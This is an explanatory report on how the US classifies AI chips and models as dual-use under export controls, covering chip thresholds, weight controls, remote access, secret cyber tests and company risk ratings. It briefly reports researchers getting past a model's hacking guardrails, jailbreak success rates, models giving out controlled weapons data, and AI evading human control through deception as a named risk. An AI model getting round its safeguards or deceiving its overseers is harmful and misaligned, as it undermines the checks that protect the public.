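# Dual-use AI: how governments classify chips and models as sensitive, and what this does to access in other countries

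## What does dual-use mean, and how do export controls work?

Dual-use goods are products, software and technical knowledge that have both civilian uses and military or otherwise dangerous ones. For example, a machine tool that cuts car parts may also cut missile parts. Governments mostly let people trade such goods freely at home, but use laws called export controls to require official permission, a licence, before some of them go abroad.

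*Sovereign by necessity* (2026) traces how AI came under export control in stages. From October 2022, the United States tightened its controls on exports to China of advanced chips and the equipment for making them. In January 2025, a US rule added the weights of the most capable closed models, which are the numbers a model learns in training and its developer keeps private. In June 2026, the Commerce Department required a licence for two models themselves. Each of these US measures affected what people in other countries could buy or use.

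### Two senses of one term

In the U.S. Code's *Definitions* for export control, a dual-use item has civilian applications and also "military, terrorism, weapons of mass destruction, or law-enforcement-related applications". The European Union's simpler definition, quoted in *Thorny Roses* (2023), a study of misuse in language technology, covers anything with both civilian and military applications. Life scientists instead use the term for well-intended research whose results someone could use to cause harm, whether or not an army is involved. *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models* (2023) compares the two senses and prefers the life-sciences one for AI.

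AI policy has drawn on both senses. A 2023 US executive order applied the label "dual-use foundation models" to systems that perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, for example by helping non-experts make biological or nuclear weapons. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) adopted that description because there was no standard one. The choice of sense affects who loses access. An export control meant to stop a rival army is at least aimed at the right people, but one meant to stop malicious amateurs misses those at home, and most of the foreigners it shuts out are harmless.

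General-purpose AI doesn't fit either sense of "dual-use" well. A strong model can check a program for errors, as programmers do every day, and finding errors that an intruder could exploit is nearly the same work. Defenders need that ability as much as attackers do. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the order of June 2026 reportedly followed a warning that researchers had found a way around a model's safety guardrails. The guardrails restricted the model's ability to find unknown software flaws and write working code to exploit them. The same product therefore supported both the permitted use and the feared one, with safeguards separating them.

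The usual legal tests are hard to apply to general-purpose AI models. Kolja Brockmann of SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, explains that export control lists cover software "specially designed or modified" for a listed item, and technical information that a listed item requires to reach its controlled performance. A model trained to guide a missile would meet such a test, but a general-purpose model was not specially designed for any listed item, even though an arms maker can put it into a targeting system. Brockmann argues that controlling every transfer of general-purpose models would seriously disrupt AI development and ordinary trade.

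*Mind the Gap* (2024) claims more broadly that AI has no distinct hardware or software component that a government could restrict without also restricting ordinary computing. This looks overstated for hardware. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) judges that the US definition of an AI chip, as revised in October 2023, did cover the relevant chips. Nobody has produced a comparable definition for software.

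### Who decides in the United States

Three US departments divide the work, according to *AI Export Controls* (Cremean, 2025). The Treasury runs sanctions against particular countries and people, the State Department licenses weapons, and the Commerce Department controls commercial goods that could serve as weapons or help to make them. Within Commerce, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does this under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and its detailed rules are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). According to BIS's *"Dual use" and other types of items subject to the EAR*, these rules cover dual-use goods and any other item that warrants control and that no other agency controls exclusively.

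In the 2018 act, Congress told the government to use export controls only after full consideration of their effect on the US economy, and only as far as necessary. The purposes it listed include stopping the spread of weapons of mass destruction, preventing terrorism, and preserving the country's "qualitative military superiority". Congress also said that national security requires American leadership in science and technology. A control on AI may therefore aim to keep a particular weapon from particular countries or groups, or to preserve a general American lead, and the arguments for these two aims differ considerably.

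The think tank CFG notes in *Double-edged tech* that many entries on the American list come from the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among 42 countries that grew out of a Cold War export control body. The arrangement's members agree on common lists of arms and dual-use goods, and each then decides on licences under its own law.

### The steps of an export decision

Exporters normally apply the rules themselves and are responsible for any mistakes. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Steps for Using the EAR* lists five facts that determine an exporter's obligations: what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, what the recipient will do with it, and what else the recipient does. Howard University's *Export Control Decision Tree* (2026) puts the official flow chart on one page.

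An exporter must first determine whether US export rules cover a product. The rules cover US-origin goods anywhere in the world, and they cover foreign-made goods in two ways. A product made abroad is covered if controlled American parts or software exceed a set share of it, commonly 25 per cent. The direct product rule also covers certain goods that a foreign factory makes with American technology or software, or with equipment derived from them. This rule matters far more for AI chips, because a chip made in Taiwan may need US government permission even if it contains no American parts. The direct product rule for advanced computing applies worldwide, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes.

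The exporter then looks for the item on the Commerce Control List, which has ten broad categories. The University of South Alabama's *Examples of dual-use items* lists them, from 0 for nuclear goods to 9 for propulsion and space vehicles. In 3A090, the main entry for AI chips, the 3 stands for electronics, the A stands for equipment and components, and the last digits identify the particular entry. Computers that contain such chips fall under 4A090. The letter E stands for technology, so the short-lived entry for model weights was 4E091. Most entries depend on technical parameters. For AI chips, the main one is total processing performance (TPP), a measure of computing power. Items that are subject to the rules but not on the list go into a residual class called EAR99 and usually need no licence.

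If an item is listed, the exporter next checks the destination. The item's entry gives the reasons for control, such as national security or missile technology, and a published chart shows which reasons apply to which countries. An "X" where the country's row meets the reason's column means the shipment needs a licence. Some entries list the destinations directly, without reference to the chart.

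An export can also need authorisation because of who will receive the item or how it will be used, whatever the item is. Such a requirement is called an end-use control, or "catch-all". Even an EAR99 item needs authorisation if the buyer is under an order denying it exports, or if the item is destined for a forbidden use such as a chemical weapons programme. For AI chips, it also matters where the recipient's parent company is based. *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes a May 2026 notice confirming that subsidiaries of companies based in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, including China, need a licence wherever they operate.

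If the earlier steps show that a licence is needed, the exporter checks for a licence exception, which is a standing permission for a described class of shipments. Exceptions generally do not lift the bans on particular users and uses. If no exception applies, the exporter applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) for a licence, and the outcome depends heavily on the review policy. Under a "presumption of denial", the applicant should expect a refusal, while "case-by-case review" means the application could be approved or refused. Exports to two countries may therefore both need a licence but have very different chances of approval. The BIS rule *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chips for China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, with conditions including independent testing of the chips in the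 United States and adequate security at the recipient.

When a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States, US law treats this as an export to that person's country, called a "deemed export". The rule does not apply to citizens, permanent residents or certain protected people, such as refugees. It matters to AI developers because they employ many foreign researchers.

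BIS can also act without changing any list. It can send a company an is-informed letter, a confidential notice that a named activity now needs a licence (Harvard Law Review, *Is Access to Fable an Export?*). The Commerce Department used such a letter in June 2026 to restrict Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two models from the American developer Anthropic. According to S&P Global (2026), the head of BIS later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the letter and did not need to. BIS can therefore impose restrictions quickly this way, and foreign customers have little chance of anticipating them.

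### Chips, weights and remote access

A government that wants to limit the use of AI abroad can control the chips, the weights, or access to either over a network.

Chips are the easiest to police because they are physical and expensive, and training an advanced model takes thousands of them in a data centre that uses a great deal of power. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) ranks chip export controls as the hardware-level enforcement mechanism furthest into use. It adds that their leverage depends on a concentrated supply chain and would weaken if production spread. Smuggling is already widespread, having replaced the legal ways around the chip definition that the 2023 revision closed. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), inspectors could keep monitoring known facilities, but finding hidden ones becomes intractable as the amount of hardware needed for a given capability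 falls.

Anyone with a copy of a model's weights and enough hardware can run the model, and the weights are a file that can be sent over the internet without passing through customs. Brockmann notes that authorities have to rely on specialised audits and digital forensics to prove a violation. The closest precedent is the US attempt to restrict exports of strong encryption in the 1990s, which failed because code is so easy to copy (*The Open-Weight Paradox*, 2026). *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) had already suggested cryptography as the likely model for controls on AI, since both are immaterial, run on general-purpose hardware and have many legitimate uses. US rules also mostly exclude publicly available software, so once a developer posts weights for anyone to download, there is generally nothing left to license. Controls on weights therefore work only while the weights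 stay secret, which depends on the developer's own computer security.

Remote access means using chips or a model over a network without possessing them. In practice it is the simplest kind of access to cut off, because the provider can close an account at once. It is harder for the provider to know which accounts to close. When the June 2026 letter barred foreign nationals, Anthropic said it had no feasible way to exclude only them at short notice, and it switched the two models off for everyone.

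The law is also least settled here. BIS said in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software in the cloud is not an export. Mayer Brown sees a pending bill, the Remote Access Security Act, as a sign that Congress thinks new authority is needed. The best argument for treating access as an export is that a rival can ask a model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation. The Harvard Law Review essay argues that this reasoning is weak, because engineers can also, with effort, work backwards from a finished program to its source code, yet the rules on deemed exports exempt finished programs.

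The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November 2026, controls rented chips indirectly. It requires a licence for the chips depending on whom the data centre will serve, but does not regulate the renting itself.

### An order from Malaysia

Suppose a Malaysian-owned company orders several thousand AI chips for a data centre near Kuala Lumpur. An American firm designed the chips and a factory in Taiwan makes them. The direct product rule brings them under US law even if they never enter the United States, and they match entry 3A090 on the list.

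The November rule added a licence requirement for chips sent to Malaysia and four other countries, on the ground that they are at higher risk of diversion, or ending up with someone who had no licence to receive them. This buyer is Malaysian-owned, so it does not qualify for the exemption for buyers with an American parent company, which applies if the seller reports the sale. Malaysian ownership adds no further obstacle, but a Chinese parent would have triggered a licence requirement wherever the buyer was located.

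The intended use of the chips can also require a licence. This separate rule applies if the seller knows that the data centre will provide Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP of computing power, and it too covers data centres anywhere in the world. Computing for commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops, is exempt. Unless an exception applies, the seller applies to BIS for a licence, and the Malaysian company has to wait for the decision.

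If the company starts renting that much capacity to a Chinese customer two years after approval, it must itself obtain a licence from BIS, even though the chips have not moved.

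## Which AI chips count as sensitive?

The chips in the Malaysian order needed a licence because they matched entry 3A090 on the US control list. The entry sets thresholds for a chip's computing power and for its computing power per unit of chip area, rather than naming products, so anyone with a chip's specifications can work out whether it exceeds them.

### The two measurements

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) prints the entry in full. It defines total processing performance (TPP) as:

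TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate computations, in trillions per second. Each computation multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a third, and running an AI model consists mostly of repeating this step. The formula multiplies by 2 because chip makers count the multiplication and the addition as separate operations. An exporter can therefore calculate the score by multiplying the advertised number of operations per second, in trillions, by the length in bits of the numbers being multiplied. BIS gives the example of a chip that does 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which scores 4,800. A chip that does 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second gets the same score.

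The formula includes bit length because a chip can usually do about twice as many operations when the numbers are half as long. Without it, the score would depend on which format the maker chose to quote. If a chip still gets different scores at different bit lengths, the highest one counts. Some chips can skip zeros, and makers often advertise the higher speed that results. BIS instead uses the speed for "dense" calculations, which don't skip zeros.

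Performance density is TPP divided by the area, in square millimetres, of the chip's logic dies (the pieces of silicon that do the computing). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added this test in October 2023. According to its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), buyers could otherwise have got round a limit on each chip by buying more, smaller chips that were equally powerful together. Dividing a chip into four equal pieces gives each piece a quarter of the TPP but the same performance density. Only dies with modern "non-planar" transistors count towards the area, so a designer can't lower the density by adding cheap, older silicon.

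The entry combines the two measurements as follows:

| Part of the entry | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

Part (a) covers the chips that worry BIS most. Part (b) covers weaker chips that a "sufficiently well-resourced actor" could still use to train large AI systems. The 2023 rule let exporters send part (b) chips to China without a licence if they notified BIS first and it raised no objection within 25 days.

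### Working out the score

Nvidia, the American company that dominates AI chip design, rates its H100 at about 990 trillion dense 16-bit operations per second. Multiplying 990 by 16 gives a TPP of about 15,800, more than three times the 4,800 threshold. The die measures 814 square millimetres, so the performance density is about 19, also more than three times the limit.

The H20, which Nvidia designed for China after the 2023 rule, does about 148 trillion such operations. Its TPP is therefore 2,368, just short of the 2,400 at which part (b) starts. Nvidia made it by disabling most of the computing capacity of a full-size H100 die, which gives a density of 2.9, just under the 3.2 in the other half of part (b). The density test worked in one respect, because Nvidia could still sell a legal chip but had to use as much silicon as for a chip almost seven times as powerful.

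The table below adds three chips that matter for recent policy, with ratings from their makers. The B200 belongs to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which followed the H100 and H200.

| Chip | Dense 16-bit operations per second (trillions) | TPP (approximate) | Multiple of 4,800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 148 | 2,400 | 0.5 |
| Nvidia H100 | 990 | 15,800 | 3.3 |
| Nvidia H200 | 990 | 15,800 | 3.3 |
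| AMD MI325X | 1,307 | 20,900 | 4.4 |
| Nvidia B200 | 2,250 | 36,000 | 7.5 |

### How the line has moved

When the Bureau of Industry and Security first restricted AI chips in October 2022, it cited China's policy of using civilian technology to modernise its armed forces. The rule then covered chips that scored at least 4,800 on an earlier version of the TPP measure and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia's A100, which came out in 2020, only just met both conditions. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800 and H800, versions of the A100 and H100 with slower connections but nearly the same processing power.

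BIS concluded that chips outside the 2022 definition were nearly as capable of training AI models as those it covered. In October 2023 it dropped the connection-speed condition, so a TPP of 4,800 was enough by itself for a chip to be covered, and added a performance density criterion. It also rewrote the measure of processing power because companies had complained that the industry had no consistent definition of an "operation". BIS's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) had likewise replaced an older measure of computer performance after the Wassenaar countries agreed on a new one.

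In the 2023 revision, BIS extended the licence requirement beyond China and Macau to a much wider group of countries, because it had learned that Chinese companies were buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centres abroad. BIS would presume approval of licence applications for most of the added countries.

Neither measurement includes memory. A chip running a trained model often spends more time fetching data than calculating, and the H20's memory was faster than the H100's, so it was much better at running models than its TPP suggested. In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security began controlling high-bandwidth memory, the fast kind that AI chips use, under part (c) of the entry. But part (c) exempts memory packaged with a processor if the package is mainly for processing. A Chinese company therefore needed a licence to buy the memory separately, but could still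 get it inside an H20.

The US government closed that gap in April 2025 by telling Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence for China, and Nvidia took a charge of $5.5 billion. In July the government said it would grant licences, and in August it agreed to do so in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. On 8 December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia and its American rival AMD could sell the H200 and MI325X to China for a 25 per cent fee, according to JD Supra, a legal news service. The H200 has a TPP of about 15,800, compared with about 2,400 for the H20, which the government had restricted eight months earlier.

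The January 2026 rule that put this into effect did not change entry 3A090. The Bureau of Industry and Security introduced case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The MI325X, with a TPP of about 20,900, narrowly qualifies. A chip's unit sales to China and Macau may not exceed half its unit sales for use in the United States, and exports may not delay American orders. Case-by-case review covers only exports from the United States to users located in China or Macau, so a Chinese company that wants the same chips for a data centre in Malaysia still faces a presumption of denial.

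Some of these conditions protect American supply and have little to do with weapons. Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, said in its announcement (2026) that controlled sales of the H200 would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". In 2022 Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, rejected the old "sliding scale" approach of staying only a couple of generations ahead and wanted as large a lead as possible. The 2026 policy looks like a return to the sliding scale, since it lets China apply for chips about one generation behind Blackwell.

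Controls also apply at the factory, which may have to rely on the designer's account of what a chip can do. Since January 2025, factories have had to presume that any advanced logic chip falls under 3A090.a. They can overcome the presumption if an approved or authorised designer vouches for the chip's figures, or if the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors and a trusted company packages it. For chips without high-bandwidth memory, the transistor limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029. The 4,800 threshold has no scheduled increase, and Morrison Foerster's list of the main changes in the November 2026 rule includes no new performance thresholds. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, that rule did leave designers in countries where advanced chips need a licence with fewer ways to overcome the presumption. A young chip company in such a country may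 now find it harder to have even a modest design made abroad.

Congress may soon take part of the decision away from BIS. In July, there was a move to add three bills on exports to China to the annual defence bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). By 4 December, the last lawmaker whose approval the plan needed had agreed to it (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). By 9 December, the House's final version of the defence bill contained all three, and Congress was on track to pass it within days (The Business Times, 2026, *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing*). One of the three, the AI Overwatch Act, would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. BIS already presumes it will deny licences for chips that powerful, so little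 would change for Chinese buyers at first. The Act would mainly make it harder for an administration to change course, as this one did over the H20 and H200.

### Is processing power the right thing to measure?

In its case for controlling chips, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2025) argues that large AI models can help to design weapons and speed up military decisions, and that developing them requires the processing power of advanced chips. Chips are also easier to police than software, because officials can count them and each chip can be in only one data centre at a time, whereas any number of people can use the same algorithm at once. Chips are hard to make as well, and BIS said in 2023 that it had aimed at "key gateway items" that Chinese companies needed and China did not produce.

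Gupta and Reddie (2026), in *The LLM Mirage*, accept that computing power is easy to measure but deny that it shows how dangerous an AI system is. Their best evidence is that Ukraine's weapons already run models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest language models, on Nvidia Jetson Orin computers roughly a fourteenth as powerful as an H200. If that ratio holds for TPP, these computers score about 1,100, well below the lowest threshold in the entry. A chip threshold also does nothing to restrict Zhousidun, a Chinese dataset for training models to find the radar and missile components on American and allied destroyers.

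BIS had partly conceded the point in 2023, when a commenter objected that Chinese weapons mostly use older chips. It replied that some weapons might not need the most advanced chips, but supercomputers and the most advanced weapons, such as hypersonic missiles, did. So the examples show that much military AI falls outside the control, but not that the control fails against the uses BIS had in mind. The relevant evidence for those uses is about large models.

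Gupta and Reddie argue that a fixed hardware threshold does not reliably limit what a rival can build. They cite DeepSeek-R1 and Tencent's Hunyuan-Large, strong Chinese models trained on chips that complied with the export rules, as cases where more efficient methods had made up for weaker hardware. DeepSeek is weaker evidence than it seems, because it reported using H800s, which had nearly all of the H100's processing power and which the October 2023 revision would have restricted. The example suggests that the 2022 threshold was set in the wrong place, and is less useful for judging how a Chinese developer would fare with chips that really were weak.

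Defenders of chip controls reply, more generally, that efficiency gains also help whoever has more chips. Suppose better methods halve the computing power needed for a given result every year, and one developer has ten times as much computing power as another. The developer with less can match the other's present model in a little over three years, but by then the other has used the same methods to build a better one and is still about three years ahead. This assumes that new methods spread quickly to both and that more computing power keeps producing better models.

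If the assumptions hold, the reply works for a government that wants to stay ahead, but not for one that wants to prevent others from ever gaining a particular ability, such as designing a pathogen. The poorer developer still gains that ability three years later, and the next one some time after that. A chip control only delays this, and the value of the delay depends on how defenders use it.

Gupta and Reddie also object on political grounds that, because the US government never defined the harm it wanted to prevent, nothing stopped officials from changing the threshold for commercial reasons. They cite the H200 decision as an example. The events of 2025 largely support their argument, since a chip does not become less dangerous when the government receives a share of the price. A government that cares only about its relative lead could still defend a higher threshold by arguing that better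 chips had appeared. But it would need to state how large a lead it wants, which the US government did not do in the January 2026 rule.

The thresholds also affect people with no connection to weapons or frontier AI. The 2023 rule exempts chips that are not designed or marketed for data centres, but only if their TPP is below 4,800. Nvidia's best gaming card at the time, the RTX 4090, scored about 5,300, and the company made a slightly slower version for China. BIS created a notification procedure for consumer chips above the limit. But because the limit is fixed and gaming cards get faster with each generation, the exemption covers fewer of the best ones over time.

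Scientists have no exemption. Simulations of the climate or of new materials often use 64-bit numbers, and because TPP multiplies operations per second by bit length, a chip reaches 4,800 with only 75 trillion 64-bit operations per second. BIS defends controls that apply regardless of a buyer's stated purpose by pointing out that China's fusion of civilian and military research makes purely civilian uses hard to identify. That argument is reasonable for China but much weaker for the other countries that the entry covers mainly because chips might pass through them. Complexity can also discourage legitimate sales. One commenter on the 2022 rule warned that smaller companies, unsure what it covered, would refuse such sales to be safe.

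Gupta and Reddie propose replacing computing thresholds with a definition of weaponisation based on intent and demonstrated capability, supported by regularly updated tests of what AI systems can do. Such tests could show that a small targeting model is dangerous and a large translation model is not. They would be of little use in deciding whether to allow a shipment of chips, because chips leave the factory before anyone has chosen which model to run on them.

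## Which AI models count as sensitive?

A chipmaker can state a chip's peak speed before selling it, but no comparable figure shows what an AI model can do. US officials have tried four criteria for deciding which software and models are sensitive: the job the software does, the computing power used to train the model, the model's performance in tests, and the content of its answers. Since November 2026 the Commerce Control List has had no entry for general-purpose models, and the main criterion in use is a set of tests that the government keeps secret.

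### Software that finds objects from above

In January 2020, BIS began requiring a licence for one narrow kind of AI software, for every destination except Canada. The entry, 0D521, covered software specially designed to train a deep convolutional neural network (a type of model that learns to recognise patterns in images) to analyse geospatial imagery. Such imagery consists of pictures and 3D measurements of the ground, mostly from satellites and aircraft. The software had to do all of the following:

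1. give the user a graphical interface for marking objects such as vehicles or houses, to produce examples of what the network should and should not look for;
2. standardise the scale, colour and rotation of the positive examples;
3. train the network on the examples;
4. find such objects in other images by matching their rotational patterns.

BIS put the software in a temporary category, where a listing lapses after a year unless the agency renews it or moves the item to a permanent entry.

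The definition was specific enough for exporters to tell whether it covered a product, but that also showed people how to avoid the control. It didn't cover software that does the same job from a command line, without a graphical interface, or software that trains a different type of network. In October 2020, nine months after the rule, Google researchers published one such network, the vision transformer, which is now used for much of the work that convolutional networks used to do. The definition also couldn't distinguish military from humanitarian use, because the same software can find tanks for an army or count flooded houses for an aid agency.

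### How much computing went into training

A general-purpose model has no single job to define it by. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 therefore used a broader description, the "dual-use foundation model". Such a model learns from broad data, mostly without human labels, has at least tens of billions of parameters (another name for its weights), and is useful in many contexts. It also performs well, or would after easy modification, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order listed three examples of the danger:

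- making it much easier for non-experts to develop or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting software flaws in many targets;
- evading human control through deception or concealment.

A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards against these uses.

It was hard to tell from this description alone whether a particular model qualified, so the order added a provisional threshold for training compute. Developers had to report any model that took more than 10^26 operations to train, or 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological sequences. They had to tell the government about their safety tests and how they protected the weights, but they didn't need permission to release or export the models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

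Anyone who knows a language model's size and the amount of its training data can estimate the number of operations:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the words and pieces of words that a model reads. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, from July 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

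6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

That is a little over a third of the US reporting threshold of 10^26, but well above the European Union's threshold of 10^25. At 40 per cent of their rated speed, 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips would need about ten weeks to do this much training and about six months to reach the US threshold. A developer has to budget for a run of that size, so it knows long in advance whether its model will cross the threshold.

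In January 2025, BIS used the same figure in 4E091, its first entry for the weights of general-purpose models. The entry covered models trained with at least 10^26 operations, unless the developer had published the weights. BIS also left out closed models weaker than the best open-weight model, since a foreign buyer could download the open one instead. Sending controlled weights almost anywhere would have required a licence, with an exception for companies based in the United States and certain allied countries. The entry applied to the weights but not to using the model over a network, so it would have affected where American developers could run their models more than who could use them.

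BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and it deleted the entry in November 2026. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, abandoning the rule left the Commerce Department without an obvious entry for Anthropic's models when it restricted them by letter in June 2026.

Training compute is a rough guide to how dangerous a model is. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, and the formula counts only those 37 billion. With 14.8 trillion training tokens, the total is about 3.3 × 10^24, less than a tenth of Llama's, but DeepSeek reported better results than Llama's on most tests. Like the fixed thresholds for chips, a fixed compute threshold quickly becomes outdated. A growing number of capable models fall below it as methods improve, and a growing number of ordinary ones exceed it as computing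 gets cheaper. Developers can also improve a model's answers by letting it reason for longer during use, which adds nothing to the training total.

These faults matter much more when the threshold keeps a foreign company from getting a model, as under 4E091, than when it only selects models for a closer look, as in the 2023 order.

### Secret tests of hacking ability

The executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), makes performance the criterion. It gave officials 60 days to develop a classified process for testing the cyber capabilities of AI models and to set the threshold for a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify after consulting other officials. The 2023 definition included biological weapons and loss of human control, but neither is a factor in this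 decision.

The order also told officials to design a voluntary framework that lets developers ask whether a model they are working on qualifies. A developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" receive the model. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

Officials had finished the framework by early August but showed it only to participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that the threshold is classified too, and that officials share it with developers and researchers only "as appropriate". Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described some of the framework's contents, citing people briefed on it. A covered model is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security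 risks, but the framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". During the government's review, the developer must keep the model in a high-security environment, limit its own employees' access and log who uses it.

The framework left out open models, which is hard to justify on security grounds. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that open models trailed closed ones in cyber capabilities by four to seven months, down from six to ten, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. Open models' safeguards are also easy to bypass. AISI cautions that the result doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the bigger jumps that closed models made in spring 2026. Officials have reason to test open models before release because they can't recall them once people have downloaded them. By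 13 August, the White House was reportedly preparing to test powerful open-weight models before release, according to PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026).

Little more has become public since. In late August, the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" models but did not name the companies taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). The framework was still unpublished by mid-October. Open questions included which models it covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing them with foreign governments (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*).

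Companies can also easily avoid the framework without breaking any rule. Officials have reportedly encouraged them to submit models as close as possible to public release, so testers might never see a powerful model that a company keeps for its own use. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, describes an "undisclosed-models loophole" and wants developers to disclose their most capable systems at every stage of development.

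The order includes a disclaimer that its section on frontier models does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Ten days later the Commerce Department required a licence for Anthropic's two models. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, calls this a stark contradiction. Legally it is less stark, because the disclaimer limits only that section and the order leaves powers under other laws, including export controls, untouched.

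The Center's evidence about practice is stronger. On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners at the government's request. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch, though officials had not yet finished the framework. OpenAI had agreed to the request, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic.

### Developers' own risk ratings

In a voluntary system, developers usually see the evidence of danger first. OpenAI assesses its models under its Preparedness Framework, which ranks "Critical" above "High". A model is Critical for cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected, critical real-world systems and develop working exploits of every severity. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

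On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that its next model, Astra, had Critical cyber capabilities. It paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and said it would test the model with government agencies.

OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build exploits from known flaws. OpenAI worried that the answers might have been in the model's training data, so it built another test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had known about. In another assessment, Astra built an attack on a well-protected browser. Once the browser opened a file, the attack could run commands on the user's computer.

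An outside evaluator, the security company Irregular, also found a large improvement. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra succeeded on 39 per cent of the company's Hard challenges, which use real software and hardware, compared with 17 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved an Elite challenge, so it is somewhat debatable how well protected a target has to be before Astra fails.

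These company ratings have no legal force, but they can influence the government. A high rating prompts the company to approach officials, and the tests behind the rating give officials evidence. OpenAI's definition is also far more precise than what is publicly known of the government's. OpenAI did not say in these announcements whether the NSA had designated Astra a covered frontier model, and there is no public sign that the NSA simply adopts company ratings.

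A company that rates its own product has reasons to rate it too low, to avoid delay, or too high, as advertising. The rating also doesn't determine who gets the model. OpenAI announced Astra's broad release on 3 September, two days after confirming that the model was Critical (*Safety overview*, 2026). It limited the most advanced cyber functions to selected users and judged that its safeguards made the rest safe enough. Under the 2023 definition, a model counted regardless of its safeguards. One reason to disregard safeguards is that they can fail. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests designed to get round its restrictions on hacking, so about one in twelve got past this layer of protection.

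### When the answer itself is the export

A foreign weapons maker can get help from a model without having its weights, but the model's answers may themselves be controlled. The State Department's arms rules cover "technical data", which includes information needed to design, produce or operate a listed weapon. The Commerce Department's rules cover "technology", meaning similar information about dual-use goods. Neither definition depends on whether a human or a machine produced the information. The design of a missile guidance system is therefore controlled whether it appears in a chatbot's answer or a leaked document, as Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues.

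The Law Reform Institute tested whether AI models produce controlled technical data, with help from an expert who had classified items for the State Department. The testers asked models from four leading American developers direct questions about several categories of weapons, without trying to get round safeguards. Every model produced information that would probably count as controlled technical data in at least one category. The testers did not build anything to check the answers, so the results do not show whether a weapons maker could use them.

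Models learn mostly from public text, and both sets of rules exempt public information, but Just Security argues that the exemption won't always apply. A model can combine scattered facts into something that nobody has published. The arms rules also recognise only certain routes to publication, such as bookshops and libraries, and a private answer to one user isn't a publication. The point about combining facts is the most important but also the hardest to apply, because someone would have to show that the answer had never appeared anywhere.

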